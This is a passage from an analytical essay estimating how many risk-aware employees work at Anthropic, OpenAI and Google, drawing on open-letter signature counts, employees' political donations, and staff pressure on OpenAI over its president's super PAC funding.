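LinkedIn also counts sales staff, who have little say over how a lab builds its models. This probably does not distort the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI much, since sales and related jobs made up 28% of OpenAI's openings, close to Anthropic's share, according to Epoch AI. Google's rate is harder to measure because Trask's figures use a headcount of 10,219, while its parent company employed nearly 200,000 people in 2025 and the signers included a security officer from Google Cloud. Leaving out signers from other parts of Google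 or counting the whole company's staff would lower the rate.

Whether Google or OpenAI employees signed the February letter at a higher rate depends on which headcount is used for Google. The 573 signers from Google are 5.6% of a headcount of 10,219, about six times OpenAI's rate, but only 0.3% of a headcount of 200,000, about a third of OpenAI's rate.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July petition, so employees who signed it were not opposing their employer. Those at Anthropic were joining their chief executive. Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google. If endorsement doubled the number of signers at Anthropic and OpenAI, they would have had 273 and 175 without it. With Google's 199, the equal rate would then be about 2.5%. OpenAI would be missing a larger share of its potential signers than Google (32% versus 21%), and Anthropic would still have about twice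 its proportional share.

Employers also shape their employees' views. Anthropic's leaders often talk about the dangers of AI, and the company had published research the month before on AI that improves itself. An engineer who signed while at Anthropic might never have thought about the matter if they had worked at Google instead. If half of Anthropic's 314 extra signers formed their views at Anthropic, spreading the staff across the three companies would give OpenAI only about 43 more signers and Google about 114.

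Signing can also spread among coworkers, as in Granovetter's model. Once a few hundred people at Anthropic had signed, a colleague who signed would be joining many coworkers, while a Google engineer in a large department may not have known anyone on the list.

The petition's cautious wording attracted people who disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google signed despite thinking that a badly handled attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Anthropic's 9.8% is therefore an imprecise measure of how many of its staff are risk-aware. It could be too high, because some signers have only mild concerns, or too low, because some very worried people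 thought the petition too weak to sign.

Even so, some of the petition's signatories were willing to object when it was risky. Jacob Coxon, David Robinson and Sofia Liguori signed in July and resigned in protest that autumn. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed, had also signed.

### When managers disagree with the letter

Letters against management's wishes are better evidence of conviction, because people with only a mild opinion have a reason not to sign. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are risk-aware. If managers endorse a letter, 40% of the risk-aware employees and 3% of the others might sign it. That gives 67 names, and 60% of them are risk-aware. If managers oppose the letter, perhaps 15% of the risk-aware employees and 0.2% of the others sign. There are now only about 17 names, but nearly 90% of them are risk-aware. (These figures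 are invented.)

Most worried employees don't sign open letters, and the share who do is smaller at labs where employees fear their managers. Comparisons between labs are therefore most reliable when managers at all of them dislike the letter about equally.

| Current employees who signed | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
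| Support for SB 1047, September 2024 | No count | 15 | 19 | 3 |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, by February 28, 2026 | Not invited | 93 | 573 | Not invited |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28, 2026 | 546 | 350 | 199 | 62 |

Google had more signers than OpenAI on the SB 1047 letter, the superintelligence statement and the Pentagon letter. OpenAI had more on *A Right to Warn*, but that letter had too few signers for the difference to mean much. OpenAI also had far more on *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI managers had endorsed. The estimate that Google is missing more than half of its potential signers therefore depends on a letter that was unusually easy to sign at OpenAI.

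The superintelligence statement comes closest to a fair test. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it, which conflicts with every frontier lab's business plan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), no senior leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, and nobody at Meta or xAI did. If the 15 signers were spread in proportion to Trask's later headcounts, about three would be at Anthropic and six at each of the other two companies. The actual numbers were six at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind. Anthropic again has more than its share, but the difference would have almost disappeared if three of its employees had not signed.

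## Employees' political donations

Unlike signing a petition, making a political donation costs money, and American law makes the donation public. Campaigns and political committees report each donor's name, job and employer to the Federal Election Commission, so donors cannot stay anonymous as signers of several of the open letters could. Some OpenAI employees also gave to opponents of a political group that the company's president had helped to fund.

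### The president's donation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate its advertising with candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push*, described its launch as a campaign against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. According to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and by October 2026 it was spending on at least 48 congressional races. The group says it supports national rules for AI and objects only to those that would stifle innovation.

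Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Bores ran for Congress and narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him, while groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him.

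Press reports put the Brockmans' donations at from $12.5 million to $50 million, depending on what they include. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. The $50 million figure sometimes refers to what the couple originally promised the group, and sometimes to what they gave to it and a pro-Trump super PAC combined.

### What employees gave

Fearn reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports $205,000 from only two. Both figures can be right, because Pho and Waldron used official filings up to the end of June, while Fearn's total includes people whom Guardrails had named to WIRED but whose gifts were due to appear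 in later filings.

The table gives Mission Local's figures for January 2025 to June 2026, excluding donations by Brockman and Dario Amodei. Scott Wiener, who wrote the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, was running for Congress in San Francisco. The super PACs Dream NYC and Public First supported Bores, the latter through an affiliate.

| Recipient | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff | Google DeepMind staff |
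|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 | No figure |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | $200,000 from 34 | $93,000 from 17 | $19,000 from 4 |
| Public First | $2.2 million from 5 | None reported | $250,000 from 1 |
| Guardrails Alliance | None reported | $205,000 from 2 | None reported |
| Dream NYC | $790,000 from 1 | $200,000 from 1 | None reported |

Apart from its president, Brockman, OpenAI's largest donors supported much the same causes as Anthropic's. This put OpenAI's staff on the opposite side from Brockman, whereas Anthropic's were on the same side as their chief executive, Amodei, who gave $1 million to Public First. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing".

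This is good evidence that OpenAI still had some risk-aware employees who would oppose one of its leaders in public, two years after so many safety researchers had left. But a few people gave most of the money. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance and another $200,000 to Dream NYC. Including his gifts to candidates, he gave roughly 70% of the OpenAI money in the table. If he had taken a job at Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI's total would have fallen from $584,000 to less than $180,000, even though the company would have lost only one potential objector.

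### Totals that seem to disagree

Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* gives totals for gifts made directly to candidates by the end of March 2026. People who listed Anthropic as their employer had given more than $880,000, and people who listed OpenAI more than $300,000. These totals end three months earlier than the table's figures for direct gifts, but they are larger because they cover all candidates, not just Bores and Wiener. Anthropic's donors had given an average of just over $12,500 each, so there were about 70 of them.

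Transformer's online tracker showed about $103,000 in donations from OpenAI's staff to Bores and Wiener as of early June. Mission Local's figures for the two candidates, which run to the end of June, add up to $179,000. Fearn's article in July cites a Transformer count of about $220,000, which also includes a third candidate, Manny Rutinel.

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First between April and June. Nearly all of that money probably came from Anthropic employees, since Mission Local found only one large donor to Public First at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI.

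The tracker also gave a headline figure of $12.6 million in "employee donations" from OpenAI. About 99% of this was Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, so a reader who saw only the total could have concluded that OpenAI's workforce was heavily funding the campaign against regulation.

Employer names in the records are sometimes out of date as well. The tracker listed Todor Markov and Cullen O'Keefe as OpenAI donors, but both had left in 2024, and Markov signed the July petition as an Anthropic employee. Their gifts totaled $11,700, about 11% of the donations to Bores and Wiener that the tracker attributed to OpenAI's staff. Such errors understate sorting because they count people who have left OpenAI as current employees.

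### Comparing the labs

The number of donors is a better guide than the amount of money, because federal law limits a person's gifts to a candidate to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general election together, and many lab employees gave the maximum. The average gift to Bores was about $5,600 at Anthropic and $5,400 at OpenAI, but a larger share of Anthropic's staff gave. Based on the LinkedIn headcounts used earlier for the July petition, the share was about 0.8% at Anthropic and 0.15% at OpenAI. That is a ratio of about five to one, compared with three to one for petition signatures.

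Donations to Wiener's campaign also allow a comparison with Google. Across the three companies, 55 people gave to him. If these donors had been spread in proportion to headcount, about 22 would have been at OpenAI and about 21 at Google. Instead, OpenAI had 17 and Google had four. OpenAI's shortfall of a little under a quarter is close to its shortfall on the petition, where it was missing a fifth of its potential signers, but five more donors would have closed the donation gap.

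Google's shortfall is much less reliable. Mission Local counted donors at Google DeepMind, while the headcount includes people elsewhere in Google. Only American citizens and permanent residents may donate, which excludes most of DeepMind's large London office and engineers in California on work visas. A lab that hires more of its staff from abroad will therefore have fewer donors, even if its staff are just as worried.

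Wealth makes a bigger difference to super PAC donations because individual gifts have no limit. Six people at Anthropic gave about $3 million to Public First and Dream NYC. An equally worried but less wealthy engineer at Meta could not have given as much, and would be much less visible in the records. Anthropic's staff may also be more used to giving money away. Transformer suggests that the effective altruism movement partly explains how much lab employees give. A survey might find that worried engineers with no ties to that movement are just as willing to object at work.

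Anthropic employees also needed less independence to give. Citation Needed's *Public First* calls Anthropic the chief funder of the Public First network, and Rozen puts the company's contribution at $40 million or more by October. An Anthropic employee who gave to Public First was supporting their employer's campaign, much as those who signed the July petition agreed with their chief executive. Each donor at OpenAI is therefore stronger evidence of conviction than each donor at Anthropic.

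Even so, some employees may have given for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Many live in San Francisco and may have liked Wiener for local reasons. Guardrails Alliance campaigns for safety rules, but also for workers' rights and against the political influence of AI billionaires. Gifts to Bores are stronger evidence of fear of catastrophe, since few people in California have another reason to care about a New York primary. Cerón Uribe told WIRED he gave because four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

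Only 17 to 33 of OpenAI's about 10,000 employees gave to Bores or Wiener, depending on how many gave to both. According to Transformer, many of the largest donors seem to work on AI safety. The records are therefore weak evidence about the views of engineers on pretraining or product teams, which are the hardest to measure in other ways.

Donation records could eventually indicate a person's views at a known date, which counts of job changes do not. But there were few safety-minded candidates to support before 2025, so anyone studying this question would have to wait for enough donors to change jobs.

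### Did employees make OpenAI back away?

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI employees also complained to the global affairs team in the spring of 2026 about the company's links to the group. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify the relationship.

On June 1, OpenAI published a statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," it added. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who later gave to Guardrails Alliance, said he was happy with the statement. Another researcher was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

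The order of events suggests that the complaints helped. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the post. This also suggests that the complaints helped, since OpenAI evidently cared how employees would react. In his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely argues that OpenAI keeps its distance from the group mainly to satisfy its scarce researchers.

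However, OpenAI had other reasons to publish the statement. Gizmodo reports that the Brockmans' donations had attracted renewed attention the week before, when a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future criticised part of an Illinois AI bill. Journalists had also caught that nonprofit's contractors paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI. An AI policy strategist in Washington said that congressional offices routinely mistook Leading the Future's wishes for OpenAI's. OpenAI might have wanted to correct that impression even if none of its employees had been unhappy. Staff pressure most likely contributed to the statement, but OpenAI might well have issued something similar without it. The Guardrails donations probably played little part, because the press reported them only in mid-July.

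Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction for them and that he had no plans to donate more. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the couple never paid the second half of their promised $50 million. Guardrails Alliance attributed the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

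Brockman's message is better evidence of employees' influence than the statement, since he mentioned their feelings himself. But Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, and it had not arrived when staff confronted Lehane in May, so Brockman may already have been having doubts. By autumn, the group was also embarrassing many of the politicians it wanted to help. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money.

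If the complaints did influence Brockman, they achieved far more than the donations, since the missing $25 million is more than 100 times what OpenAI's employees gave to Guardrails Alliance. Even if their objections raised the chance that he would withhold it by only one percentage point, the expected effect was $250,000, which is more than those gifts. Anthropic employees could donate to the same candidates, but they could not confront Lehane in a staff meeting or make Brockman feel that he was hurting his own colleagues. This favours keeping some risk-aware people at OpenAI.

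It is less certain what the employees won from the company itself. Transformer found that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and that the head of the group's affiliated nonprofit had named OpenAI as one of four funders and said that "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had funded the group or its affiliates, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved. The statement employees obtained was therefore either a public clarification of something already true or, if the nonprofit's head was right, an inaccurate reassurance.

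OpenAI made a more substantial change in its own lobbying. Employees had said they were disappointed that it supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars to defeat the man who had co-written it. At the end of June, it still had $31.5 million, while Guardrails Alliance, the group that OpenAI's employees had supported, had nearly $400,000.
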